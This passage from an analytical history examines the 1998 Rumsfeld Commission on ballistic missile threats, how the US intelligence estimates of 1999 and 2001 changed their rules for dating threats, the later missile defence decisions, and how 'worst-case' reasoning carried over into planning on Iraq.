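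Concealment also affects how much analysts can learn from finding nothing. Rumsfeld told the Armed Services Committee that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Strictly speaking it is, but the evidence is weak when the other side is good at hiding. Suppose analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that a country has a secret ICBM programme, and a search finds no sign of it. (The numbers are invented.) If a real programme would escape the search half the time, the chance that one exists falls to

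(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 25 percent

If a search would miss a real programme nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists only to 37.5 percent. The commissioners were right that a failed search should not reassure anyone much when concealment is good. But a failed search should never make a programme seem more likely, and if analysts assume near-perfect concealment, almost no failed search can change their minds.

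Garwin recalled that the commissioners began with the hypothesis that a country had a modern long-range missile programme, worked out what it would need, and asked which facts supported or contradicted the hypothesis. Graham said they kept checking their different assumptions against the data. In *Speech by Robert D. Walpole* (1998), Walpole, the senior intelligence officer responsible for strategic and nuclear programmes, disputed the implied contrast between the commission's method and the agencies'. He said that analysts often had to make judgments without good evidence, and that both groups used inputs as well as outputs. In his view, the biggest difference was that the agencies had to attach likelihoods to their scenarios and the commission did not. He agreed that the commission's scenarios were possible.

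### The Taepo Dong 2 and the No Dong precedent

The commissioners based their warning about North Korea's Taepo Dong 2 missile, for example, on partial evidence. They had evidence that North Korea was "working hard" on the missile, but they could not determine how far along it was. They knew that the country had well-developed test facilities and a large missile industry, and that it had already built the No Dong, which uses an enlarged Scud engine.

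North Korea still had to finish the missile and show that its stages worked in flight. The Rumsfeld Commission judged that once the missile was ready, North Korea could test it within six months of deciding to do so. The United States would probably not learn of that decision much before the launch. If North Korea considered the test a success, it could deploy the missile rapidly.

The last step relied on the No Dong missile, which North Korea had reportedly tested only once, in 1993. The agencies expected any country to run a regular series of tests before producing and deploying a missile, because the United States and the Soviet Union had done so. North Korea produced and deployed the No Dong without one. Garwin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the missile was deployed at about the time of its test and was on sale by then. Graham said the United States understood what had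 happened about three years after deployment. An estimate that allowed several years for testing would have wrongly led officials to expect warning before deployment.

The commissioners concluded that the United States might have very little warning before North Korea deployed the Taepo Dong 2. The missile could reach major cities and bases in Alaska and the smaller, westernmost Hawaiian islands. A lighter version might reach as far as Phoenix, Arizona, and Madison, Wisconsin, but it would take longer to develop and would probably need another flight test.

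The No Dong shows that North Korea was willing to deploy a missile after one known test, and that American intelligence could take years to notice. It is weaker evidence about whether North Korea could build a working Taepo Dong 2, which had to separate and ignite a second stage in flight, because the No Dong has only one stage. A single success is also little evidence of reliability, since a missile that fails half the time will still pass one test half the time. A government that mainly wanted to frighten its neighbours might accept an unreliable missile, but Garwin told the senators that he did not expect any of these countries to deploy long-range missiles widely before a successful flight, which would be "rash even for these countries".

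The agencies' view of this missile was close to the commission's. Walpole said they basically agreed with the commission about North Korea, and they had written in a classified report in March 1998 that North Korea could test the Taepo Dong 2 that year. They disagreed more with the commission about Iran, Iraq and how much warning to expect.

### The four conclusions

All nine members endorsed four conclusions:

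1. Hostile and potentially hostile nations were making concerted efforts to acquire ballistic missiles with biological or nuclear payloads. These efforts posed a growing threat to the United States, its forces abroad and its allies, in addition to the existing threat from Russia and China. The newer missile powers would not match American accuracy or reliability. But they could cause major destruction in the United States "within about five years of a decision" to seek that ability, or ten years for Iraq. For several of those years, the United States might not know about the decision.
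2. The threat was broader, more mature and evolving more rapidly than the intelligence agencies had reported.
3. The agencies' ability to give timely and accurate estimates of missile threats was eroding, and they needed more resources and better methods.
4. Warning times were shrinking. Under "some plausible scenarios", the United States "might well have little or no warning before operational deployment".

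The scenarios in the fourth conclusion were ways a country could avoid the usual course of development. It could buy a complete missile, as Saudi Arabia had bought the CSS-2 from China in 1988. It could put its missiles in another country; Rumsfeld pointed out that Iranian missiles in Libya would be about 1,500 km closer to the United States. It could also launch shorter-range missiles from ships or aircraft, or shorten its own programme, perhaps by testing on another country's territory. The commission recommended only that the government review any policy that relied on long warning and revise it where appropriate.

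Without the words "under some plausible scenarios", the fourth conclusion would describe every missile programme. Rumsfeld left out that qualification when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We are in an environment of little or no warning." The written conclusion is easier to defend because it requires only that some route to a missile would escape notice, which the No Dong makes credible.

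Blechman and Graham explained the five years in the first conclusion more carefully. Blechman told the Heritage Foundation that the commissioners did not mean five years from the date of the report. Graham told the senators that the country might be "on a five-year clock, but not know when the clock started".

### What the commissioners said about intent

Most of the report, including the figures for North Korea, Iran and Iraq, describes capability. But the commissioners also made claims about what governments wanted and would do:

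- North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were already pursuing missiles for that purpose.
- Emerging missile powers wanted to restrain the United States in their regions and were highly motivated to hide their programmes.
- Russia and China were unlikely to cut back their exports of missile technology soon.
- Short of radical political change, countries with missile programmes would probably continue them as a high priority.

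The last two are likelihood estimates, which required evidence about money, politics and strategy. The commissioners offered some, reporting, for example, that Russian help had greatly accelerated Iran's programme and that China had transferred missiles to Pakistan.

The claim about threatening American territory had less support in the public summary, which relied mainly on how much North Korea and Iran were spending and which components Iran was seeking. The commissioners also conceded that both programmes might be "aimed primarily at regional adversaries". Heavy spending on missiles would fit regional aims too, although seeking an engine useful in an ICBM is somewhat stronger evidence for the claim. The full report may have contained better evidence.

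If a government already gives high priority to threatening the United States, it has presumably decided to build the missile, and the five years have begun. The commissioners did not say when either government had decided, but this claim gave readers a reason to assume that both already had.

Rumsfeld went further after General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, responded to the report in an August 1998 letter to Senator James Inhofe. Shelton wrote that a rogue state was unlikely to acquire an ICBM quickly and without detection through foreign help and an unconventional, high-risk programme. "We view it as a fact," Rumsfeld told the senators. There were precedents for each part of this scenario, as countries had sold missiles, based them abroad, and deployed them after little testing. But no hostile new missile power had combined these shortcuts to acquire an ICBM, which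 was the event Shelton had called unlikely. The precedents made that event more plausible but did not establish how probable it was.

At the same hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman asked how Rumsfeld would answer critics who said the report relied on worst-case assumptions. Rumsfeld cited the commission members' experience and unanimity and the number of briefings, and said that anyone who made the charge had not read the report. He did not say whether five years was a typical development time or a fast one.

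### Two five-year figures

The agencies had used a five-year figure too, for India, Israel and Japan. The commissioners gave a similar one for two hostile countries.

| Country | Agencies, 1995 | Commission, July 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| India, Israel, Japan | As few as five years, but unlikely to try | No five-year forecast |
| North Korea | Taepo Dong 2 in service between 2000 and 2005 at the earliest; a longer-range ICBM probably after 2010 | About five years from a decision |
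| Iran | Not in less than 15 years | About five years from a decision |
| Iraq | At least 15 years, even without sanctions and with substantial foreign help | Ten years |

Garwin called the differences between the two documents "more apparent than real", because the commission had not forecast that any of these missiles would appear. He was right about the headline conclusions but not about Iran, where both groups made claims about capability that cannot both be true of the same missile built under the same conditions.

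The conditions differed, however. For India, Israel and Japan, the agencies relied on successful space programmes with advanced engines, whereas the commissioners thought a well-developed Scud industry was enough if the country had outside help. According to the CIA text, Iran lacked the technical depth to move up to ICBMs "without substantial foreign assistance", and the commissioners assumed it would get that assistance. Garwin's statement of the forecast in *Keeping Enemy Missiles at Bay* (Garwin 1998) also required a well-financed programme that made good use of technology and advice from Russia, China and other missile powers.

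The commissioners also expected cruder weapons, writing that new missile powers did not need large numbers of missiles or American standards of accuracy, safety or reliability. Blechman said teams of engineers at rocket companies had advised them on how long the work would take. Those companies might profit from a larger threat, and Garwin later said he took what contractors told him "with a grain of salt", but their engineers knew how to build rockets. Modern computers had also made some of the design work easier.

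Part of the gap may come from the estimates having different endpoints. The commissioners' five years could end with a first flight, while the agencies assumed about five years of flight tests before an ICBM was ready for use. If the agencies' 15 years for Iran ended with an operational missile, they expected a first flight no earlier than about year ten. The estimates for a first flight would then differ by about five years, not ten. The commissioners rejected the assumption that testing had to take five years, so the two groups also disagreed about how soon after its first flight a missile would be usable.

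The figure for Iraq was less stable. In July the commissioners wrote that Iraq could pose an ICBM threat within ten years if it made a determined effort once UN controls were lifted. By September Rumsfeld had told senators that the figure for Iraq was five years, the same as for North Korea and Iran. He said that the ten-year figure had assumed sanctions and inspections would remain, and that they now seemed likely to end. But the public summary had already counted the ten years from the end of those controls. Neither Rumsfeld nor Blechman, who repeated the new figure at the Heritage Foundation, cited new evidence about Iraq's factories or engineers that would justify halving the time.

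### Garwin on how others used the report

Supporters of missile defence welcomed the report at once. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the report gave Congress a stronger case for urgent development. Less than two weeks after the report's release, Garwin wrote in the *New York Times* that he was "alarmed" to see people treat the findings as support for a national missile defence.

Garwin accepted the threat assessment but objected to using it to justify a particular weapon. An attacker could divide a biological payload into dozens or hundreds of small bombs soon after the rocket burned out, too many for the planned system to intercept. It could also hide a nuclear warhead inside a large balloon, so that an interceptor would hit the balloon but miss the warhead. A short-range missile launched from a ship would avoid the system entirely. Garwin preferred to stop the spread of missiles where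 possible, threaten retaliation, and be ready to destroy an ICBM before launch. In September 1998 he wrote to Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, that if nine people of the same quality as the commissioners spent six months studying the planned defence, they would agree that it would be ineffective against the likely threat.

By 2002 he was more direct about the commission's origins. He told Frontline that supporters of missile defence in Congress had created it to endorse a threat that would help their cause. He had believed this before he joined, but he thought the country ought to know about the threat and that he would deal with misuse of the findings when it came. He said Congress had mostly been careful not to say that the commission favoured a missile defence, but the press had not been, and he had obtained a correction from the *New York Times*.

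Critics, later including Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, faulted the report for describing what could happen instead of what was likely. Garwin replied that the commissioners had been precise about this: "We're saying what could happen." But he added that if he had been in charge, he would probably have changed the terms of reference so that the commission assessed what was likely.

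Garwin gave his own estimate of likelihood in the same interview. He considered the ICBM threat from North Korea, Iran and Iraq "negligible", because any of these countries could seriously damage the United States sooner and more cheaply by other means, such as a short-range missile launched from a ship.

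## 1998 to 2002: North Korea's launch and the rewritten estimate

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the Rumsfeld Commission reported, North Korea launched a rocket that flew over Japan. Many in Washington took this as proof that the commissioners had been right. A year later the intelligence agencies published a new missile estimate that gave much more space to what countries could do, and the threat to the United States seemed several years closer.

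### The Taepo Dong 1

American officials anticipated the launch as much as two weeks ahead, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Launches Staged Rocket That Overflies Japanese Territory*, which gave them time to send special ships and aircraft to watch. They expected a two-stage medium-range missile, the Taepo Dong 1. North Korea then announced that it had launched a satellite, and by 14 September the State Department had concluded that the North had tried to orbit a very small one and failed.

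The rocket had a No Dong as its first stage, a Scud as its second and a small solid-fuel third stage. Walpole (1998), in *North Korea's Taepo Dong Launch and Some Implications*, conceded that the agencies had not included the third stage in their projections, and added that outside experts who had studied the same intelligence had missed it too. The stages separated, but the third failed while its motor was burning.

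The separation mattered because North Korea had not shown before that it could make several stages work together in flight. Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, called the separation and the solid-fuel stage the significant revelations, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 16 September, 1998* (1998).

North Korea had not shown that it could bring a warhead back through the atmosphere. A satellite stays in orbit, so launching one does not require a heat shield. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) later explained that a country can use a space launch to test a missile's whole booster and usually its guidance system, but not a warhead's re-entry.

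North Korea also had not shown that it could send a useful payload a long distance. If the third stage had worked, the structure of a re-entry vehicle would have taken up about two-thirds of the payload. A hypothetical 150 kg payload, for example, would leave 50 kg for the weapon. The agencies thought the actual weight left over was probably too little for an early nuclear weapon, though it might be enough for a chemical or biological one. They also expected the missile to be too inaccurate to have much chance of hitting even a large city.

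Published figures for the rocket's range varied widely. One official told the *New York Times* that it could travel 3,500 km with a working third stage, while the journalist Tim Furniss reported a Defense Department figure of 5,950 km. The rocket would be an intermediate-range missile by the first figure and an ICBM by the second. Walpole said it could carry small payloads more than 5,500 km, and that without the third stage it could carry several hundred kilograms about 2,000 km.

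William Schneider, one of the commissioners, told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) that a country able to put a payload in orbit has an ICBM capability. Such a country's booster is fast enough, but a weapon also needs a warhead heavy enough to do serious damage and a shield to protect it during reentry. The first American satellite weighed only 14 kg, as Walpole pointed out, and it went up on a rocket that the agencies did not consider an ICBM.

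### Whether the launch proved the commission right

On 24 August, a week before the launch, General Shelton had sent Senator Inhofe the letter that Rumsfeld later attacked. In excerpts printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* (1999), Shelton wrote that the Joint Chiefs remained confident that the agencies could give "the necessary warning" if a rogue state developed and deployed an ICBM by its own efforts. Anyone who read this in September could easily have thought that North Korea had just refuted it.

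But North Korea had not deployed an ICBM, and American analysts had been following the Taepo Dong programme since the early 1990s. Rumsfeld did not dispute Shelton's sentence as written. He told senators that the United States could probably track a purely indigenous programme, but that none existed because every country of concern was getting foreign help.

The Rumsfeld Commission had made no forecast about the Taepo Dong 1. The pages on North Korea in its public summary discuss the No Dong and the Taepo Dong 2, but not this rocket. The launch did support the commission's more general warnings of "a high risk of continued surprise" and of countries using "unexpected development patterns". The third stage was a good example of both, and it made it harder to doubt that North Korea was serious about long-range rockets.

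The launch offered less support for the five-year figure. Walpole estimated that North Korea had taken about ten years to go from deciding to acquire an ICBM to conducting a flight test, twice the commission's figure, and it had still not deployed anything. However, the agencies had inferred the date of the decision and could have been wrong by several years. The commission's figure also applied to a country that already had a well-developed Scud industry and could get the foreign help available in 1998. North Korea may have had neither in 1988, so the ten years do not refute the commission's figure.

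In 1994 the agencies judged that North Korea could test the Taepo Dong 1 that year and deploy it as early as 1996. They expected North Korea to begin testing the Taepo Dong 2 within a few years and to deploy it in 2000 or later. But the Taepo Dong 1 first flew in 1998, and the Taepo Dong 2 had still not flown by September 1999, when the agencies reviewed these forecasts.

The National Intelligence Council concluded that the agencies had expected flight tests years too early and had underestimated what the Taepo Dong 1 could do. It credited them with correctly forecasting when North Korea would have a booster capable of ICBM range. This was generous, since they had expected a different rocket and the one that flew had failed. Still, their error about the timing of flight tests was the opposite of the lag the commissioners had complained of.

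Critics also used the launch against the 1995 estimate. The Heritage Foundation paper *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* (Spencer, 1999) pointed out that the agencies had thought North Korea unlikely to obtain the technology for a longer-range operational ICBM, and that less than three years later the country tested a rocket "with ICBM potential". But the agencies had meant a missile in service with a longer range than the Taepo Dong 2, so a failed satellite launch on a smaller rocket did not contradict them.

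### Three changes to the yardstick

In their new estimate, released in September 1999, the agencies expected that over the next 15 years the United States would most likely face ICBM threats from North Korea as well as Russia and China, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. Four years earlier they had expected no new country to threaten the 48 contiguous states by 2010. The new estimate ran to 2015, which accounts for part of the difference. Joseph Cirincione, who directed the non-proliferation project at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argued that almost all of the difference came from three changes in what the agencies counted as a threat.

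Cirincione and Walpole both considered the greater attention to what countries "could" do the most important change. For each country, the agencies now judged when it could first test an ICBM and when it was likely to. Some of their own analysts objected. The estimate's preface records their view that the prominence of missiles that countries might be able to develop "gives more credence than is warranted to developments that may prove implausible".

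The agencies also began to count a missile as a threat from its first successful flight rather than from its deployment, as they had in earlier estimates. They reasoned that a government wanting to frighten Washington might need only one or two missiles and a single test. By their account, this change made the projected dates of threats "a few years" earlier. Cirincione put the difference at five years, because the agencies had previously assumed five years between a first test and deployment.

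The right figure depends on the country. North Korea had deployed the No Dong after one known test. India flew its Agni 1 missile in February 1994 and the longer-range Agni 2 in April 1999. Cirincione noted in 2000 that India had yet to put the missile into production, although it had ample money and had said it intended to deploy it. The date of a first flight therefore predicts reasonably well when a government can start making threats, but poorly when it will have a dependable weapon.

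Finally, the agencies now counted missiles that could reach any of the 50 states, including Alaska and Hawaii. Cirincione calculated that this could reduce the range required by some 5,000 km, the distance from Seattle to the far end of Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Walpole denied taking advantage of the Aleutians. He told the senators that the classified estimate showed which cities each missile could reach, and that the list included Anchorage and Honolulu as well as Seattle, Atlanta and Miami. Even so, Anchorage is much closer to North Korea than Los Angeles. The Gates panel had called the neglect of Alaska and Hawaii foolish in 1996, so the change was easy to justify, but it made the threat look nearer.

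### One missile under the old and new rules

The Taepo Dong 2 shows how much an estimate depends on its rules. In 1999 the agencies said the two-stage version could carry several hundred kilograms, enough for an early nuclear weapon, to Alaska and Hawaii. It would need a lighter payload to reach the western half of the United States. Most analysts thought North Korea could test it at any time. This example assumes a successful flight in 1999 and, like the older estimates, another five years to deployment.

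| What counts as a threat | Date of the threat |
|---|---|
| A deployed missile that can reach the 48 contiguous states | None, because they are out of range |
| A deployed missile that can reach any of the 50 states | 2004 |
| A flight-tested missile that can reach any of the 50 states | 1999 |

The missile is the same in every row, though someone who compared only the headlines of the 1995 and 1999 estimates might conclude that North Korea had made a major technical advance.

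The distinction between "could" and "likely" made little difference to this missile, because most analysts thought North Korea probably would test it in 1999 unless politics got in the way. It made a much bigger difference to Iran. Most analysts believed that Iran could test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years, but they split into three groups over when it was likely to test one that could threaten the United States:

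- One group thought a test likely before 2010 and very likely before 2015.
- Another put the chance at 50 percent at most by 2010, rising above 50 percent by 2015.
- The last gave it less than an even chance even by 2015.

Walpole explained to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee how each group of analysts had reached its view. The most pessimistic, including Walpole, started from what Iran could do and added a few years for problems. Others said "this is still rocket science" and added more years. A third group thought politics might also dissuade Iran from trying. Walpole called all three positions defensible. The groups differed mainly in how much delay they expected, so a reader who saw only the "could" date would have missed most of the disagreement.

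Soon after the estimate came out, on 24 September 1999, North Korea announced that it would stop testing missiles while it negotiated with Washington, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence Estimate Warns of Rising Missile Threats*. Engineers could still have prepared a Taepo Dong 2 for launch, but a launch had become less likely, so for North Korea, too, the earliest possible date was no longer the likely one.

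The estimate changed partly because of the new rules and partly because the agencies now thought the Taepo Dong 2 could fly farther. In the mid-1990s they thought it could carry between several hundred and a thousand kilograms for 4,000 to 6,000 km. By the end of 2001 they thought the two-stage version could carry several hundred kilograms up to 10,000 km, and that a third stage would extend this to 15,000 km. The lighter payload accounts for some of the increase, and the third stage seen in 1998 accounts for some more. The Taepo Dong 2 had never flown, so the agencies had no flight test to check their revised figures against.

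Walpole named two other substantive changes. The agencies now had less faith in the Missile Technology Control Regime's export controls, and they now considered that a country might copy a three-stage Taepo Dong 1, which they had not done in 1995. Cirincione was right that the change of rules had a large effect, but "almost all" was probably too strong.

### Critics on both sides

Cirincione complained mainly that the estimate no longer predicted much. When senators asked whether Iran was likely to have an ICBM in five or ten years, they got a range of opinions instead of a joint view. Cirincione told them that anything could happen in ten years and that they needed to know what was most probable.

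Cirincione also thought the agencies had been selective about politics. They had projected missile programmes "independent of significant political and economic changes", which ruled out a friendlier Iran or a North Korean collapse. Yet they left out Japan, which could build an ICBM quickly, because they did not expect it to want one. He argued that if the agencies were going to consider what could happen, they should give a North Korean collapse as much attention as a North Korean missile. He also thought they had said too little about falling missile numbers. *Assessing the Ballistic Missile Threat* (Cirincione, 2000) reports that the number of Soviet and then Russian long-range missiles fell from 2,318 in the 1980s to about 1,100.

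The point about selectiveness is sound, because a list of only bad possibilities will make any threat look worse. But politics is hard to forecast. Cirincione himself told the senators that he did not believe the North Korean regime could survive another five to ten years, and it did.

Walpole answered that the agencies still judged what was likely. The day after the estimate came out, he read a newspaper quote from someone at the Carnegie Endowment complaining that it covered only what countries could do. Walpole called to point out that the judgments about what was likely were in italics, and by his account the critic admitted to not having read it yet. He said that comparing the 1995 estimate with the Rumsfeld Commission's report was "an apples and oranges thing", because the estimate dealt only with what was likely and the report only with what was possible. He thought an honest analysis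 needed both.

This fairly described most of the commission's report but not the 1995 estimate. Osias, who oversaw the estimate's drafting, had said that it mostly gave the earliest reasonable dates, and its forecast for Iran relied on technical and economic limits, which are matters of capability. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, asked Walpole why the agencies now thought Iran could test an ICBM within a few years. Walpole replied that the earlier forecast had concerned likely deployment, not possible tests. That explains part of the difference between the forecasts, but the agencies had also changed their minds about what Iran could do.

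Walpole told the senators that the agencies now believed some countries could test an ICBM in less than the five years the commission had estimated.

Other critics thought the agencies had not gone far enough. In October 1999 William Graham, one of the commissioners, told a House committee that the agencies put "too much weight on intentions" without considering how these might change. Spencer considered the new estimate a great improvement on the 1995 one but still less credible than the commission's report. He complained that it neglected testing in another country. North Korea could ship a Taepo Dong 2 to Iran or Pakistan, for example, and test it there without technically breaking its promise. Spencer did not say how likely this was. His list of neglected routes might help someone planning surveillance, but it does not show which routes to expect, which is what Cirincione wanted to know.

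Cirincione and Schneider came closer to agreement when they discussed warning. Cirincione called the commission's conclusion about "little or no warning" "somewhat hysterical", and took it to mean that Americans could wake up tomorrow to find Argentina had a missile able to hit them. He left out the commissioners' qualification, "under some plausible scenarios". Cochran then asked both men how much warning there would be if Iran decided to develop a missile like the Taepo Dong 1. Schneider said Iran could have one "by the weekend" if someone flew in finished missiles on a 747. Cirincione said the warning would be years if Iran built the missile itself, and very short if it smuggled one in piece by piece. Their answers were compatible, but they disagreed about whether a secret purchase was likely enough to plan around.

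### The wording in 2001

The agencies defined their terms more carefully in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2001). A "could" date now meant the earliest a country could test a missile if it worked as fast as possible and met no significant delays. Analysts set "likely" dates by allowing for technical trouble, motives, politics and money. The agencies called the "could" dates hypothetical and wrote that countries were "much less likely" to test by them than by the "likely" dates.

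Some of this is simple arithmetic, since a test can never be more probable by an earlier date than by a later one. The word "much" is useful because it makes clear that readers should not treat the early date as a forecast. This partly answered the dissent of 1999. The agencies still gave no percentages, so readers could not tell whether a "could" date meant a 2 percent chance or a 20 percent chance.

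All the agencies agreed that Iran could first launch an ICBM or space rocket in the middle of the decade, but they thought the second half more likely. One agency doubted that Iran would conduct a successful test before 2015. The others had become more confident about Iran, and most now placed it alongside North Korea among the countries most likely to pose an ICBM threat. North Korea had meanwhile extended its halt on testing until 2003, provided that talks with Washington continued.

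### How far the report changed the estimates

The commissioners were partly responsible for the new method. *Ballistic Missile Threat and U.S. Policy* (1998), a set of talking points written the day before the commission released its report, said the agencies would try to adopt many of the commission's recommendations on analysis. But the agencies still stood by their own assessment from March 1998. Former commissioners later read drafts of the 1999 estimate, and the agencies hired missile contractors to work out what a country could build quickly, much as the commission had done.

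The commissioners were one of several influences. The Gates panel had already asked for more attention to Alaska, Hawaii and unexpected routes to a missile. In October 1998, in a memorandum prompted by the Taepo Dong launch, the agencies had begun dating threats from a missile's first successful flight. When Senator Fred Thompson brought up the third stage in 2000, Walpole said the agencies had changed their methodology because they had missed it, and now looked at what could happen before judging how likely it was. The launch probably made the commissioners' advice much harder to ignore, but the advice also gave the agencies a ready explanation of what had gone wrong.

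### The decisions on missile defence

On 24 July 1998, before the launch, the Heritage Foundation, which supported missile defence, was already presenting the commission's report as a warning that the threat "may be immediate". In 1999 Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act, which made it American policy to deploy a defence against a limited missile attack as soon as technologically possible. Congress voted after both the report and the launch, so their effects are hard to separate.

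President Clinton signed the act but postponed the deployment decision until 2000. His administration planned to consider the threat, the technology, the effect on nuclear arms reductions with Russia, and the cost. It had also pushed back the earliest date for a working system from 2003 to 2005. The new estimate made the threat look more urgent, but it could not settle the questions of technology, arms reductions, and cost.

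One judgment in the estimate also weakened the case for a missile defence. The agencies thought that an attack on US territory with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon would probably come by some means other than a missile, such as a truck, ship or aeroplane. Senator Carl Levin got Walpole to agree that a missile defence would stop none of these. Schneider accepted the judgment if it included terrorists and hoaxers, but thought that a hostile government was more likely to use a missile. This estimate of likelihood gave less support to the programme than the agencies' list of missiles that countries could build.

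The technology was not ready either. In October 1999 an interceptor hit its target, but the target carried a satellite-navigation receiver that reported its position. The interceptor's sensors first found a large, bright decoy balloon, and according to Cirincione they found the warhead only because it was near the balloon. The next test, in January 2000, failed. On 1 September 2000 Clinton left the decision to the next president, saying he did not have enough confidence in the technology.

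Many people mistakenly believed that the Rumsfeld Commission had recommended a missile defence. At the February 2000 hearing, Levin read out a *Washington Post* editorial stating that the panel had "urged the deployment". Schneider confirmed that this was wrong and that the commission's charter had not covered the question of deployment.

George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, wanted a broader missile defence than the ABM Treaty allowed. In December 2001 he gave Russia the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. By then Rumsfeld was Bush's defence secretary and Paul Wolfowitz, another commissioner, was his deputy. Their report had taken no position on missile defence, but they could now argue for it inside the government.

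## 2001 to 2007: Iraq and the arguments over worst-case planning

While Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense, from January 2001 to December 2006, officials applied the commission's question, what an adversary could do if it tried, to military planning, terrorism and Iraq. Critics later blamed this way of thinking for the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They were partly right, but intelligence agencies had claimed that Iraq possessed banned weapons, whereas the commission's main claim was only that certain states could build missiles.

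### Planning without a named enemy

In the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces mainly to fight two regional wars on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War. In its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, sent to Congress in September 2001, Rumsfeld's officials adopted a "capabilities-based" approach. They argued that nobody could know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the means it might use. Planners would identify those means and then work out what American forces needed to defeat them.

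This amounts to estimating what any adversary could do, whereas the commissioners had asked what North Korea or Iran could do. Before the review came out, an official quoted in DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* said that lists of possible enemies did not matter, because planners could still forecast dangers such as terrorism, ballistic missiles, cyberwarfare and efforts to keep American forces out of a region.

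American strategists had begun moving from threat-based to capability-based planning in the early 1990s, before the commission, according to the Strategic Studies Institute, an Army research centre. The approach makes sense for a warship that will serve for 30 years, since its designers cannot know whom it will fight. It is less helpful for setting a budget, because planners can always add to the list of things an unnamed enemy might do. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) called it "intellectually lazy" for letting planners avoid studying real adversaries.

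### "Unknown unknowns"

On 12 February 2002 a reporter cited reports that no evidence directly linked Baghdad to some terrorist organizations, and asked Rumsfeld whether any evidence showed that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Rumsfeld replied that there were known knowns, known unknowns, and "unknown unknowns", which "we don't know we don't know", according to the transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002). He said the unknown unknowns tended to be the difficult ones. When a second reporter objected that the question had been about evidence, Rumsfeld said he could also have answered that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He had made the same point to senators about missiles in 1998.

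Rumsfeld brought the phrase with him from the commission. Ryan (2010), in *Filling in the "Unknowns"*, quotes him using it in 1998, and Rumsfeld recalled in his 2011 memoir that he had heard a version of it from fellow commissioner William Graham.

The remark is a sound warning against complacency, but it did not answer the reporter's question. Many other governments might equally have had unknown dealings with terrorists. Rumsfeld also did not apply the same doubt to claims that Iraq was a threat. Minutes earlier he had said, without reservation, that Iraq "has an active weapons of mass destruction program".

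In a documentary by Errol Morris, Rumsfeld added that people can learn more about unknown unknowns only "by imagining what they might be" (quoted in Danner 2014, *Donald Rumsfeld Revealed*). Imagining dangers can help an analyst decide where to look, but the analyst still needs evidence to determine which of them exist.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's reaction in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same title. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was even a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our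 response". Cheney added, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

Cheney was speaking in a closed meeting about one especially frightening threat, and his words are known from Suskind's reporting. Suskind argued that they became a general standard for the administration. In *Doctrinal Errors*, an American Prospect piece, he said the doctrine separated analysis from action and made suspicion alone enough to act on.

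The rule sets a low threshold for action and calls for the same response to every probability above it. Even a 1 percent chance of a nuclear bomb in a city justifies a great deal of effort, but a government that responds identically to a 1 percent danger and a 90 percent danger cannot decide which to deal with first. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that the administration had not treated every such threat as certain. Officials had to choose among them on some other basis, and the magazine concluded that the doctrine really served to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis.

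### What the agencies claimed about Iraq

The agencies produced their estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, about three weeks after a senator asked for it, instead of the usual several months. Robert Walpole, who had presented the 1999 missile estimate, also oversaw this one. The summary, *Key Judgments* (2002), contains several kinds of claim, and some proved more accurate than others when compared with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country after the invasion.

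| Claim in October 2002 | Kind of claim | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" | Likelihood estimate, high confidence | No biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | Likelihood estimate, moderate confidence | No attempt to do so after 1991 |
| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of acquiring fissile material abroad | Conditional timeline | Never tested |

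The first two claims did the most to make the case for war. They concerned what Iraq already had or was doing, so a search could prove them wrong, and it did. The third was never disproved because Iraq never met its condition. President Bush also used it in a speech in Cincinnati in October 2002, when he said that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it managed to produce, buy or steal enough highly enriched uranium.

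The agencies had used a conditional timeline for Iraq's nuclear programme since the 1990s, according to the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to explain the intelligence failure. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough fissile material on its own, but in 1997 they admitted that they did not know whether that period had begun. By 2002 most of them had decided that the programme had restarted around the end of 1998, when inspectors left. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no persuasive evidence of a restart, so it would not set a timetable for "activities it does not now see happening".

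### When "could" became evidence

Most agencies changed their minds about Iraq's nuclear programme because of aluminium tubes. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and they obtained samples when a shipment was intercepted. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but Energy Department specialists thought they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

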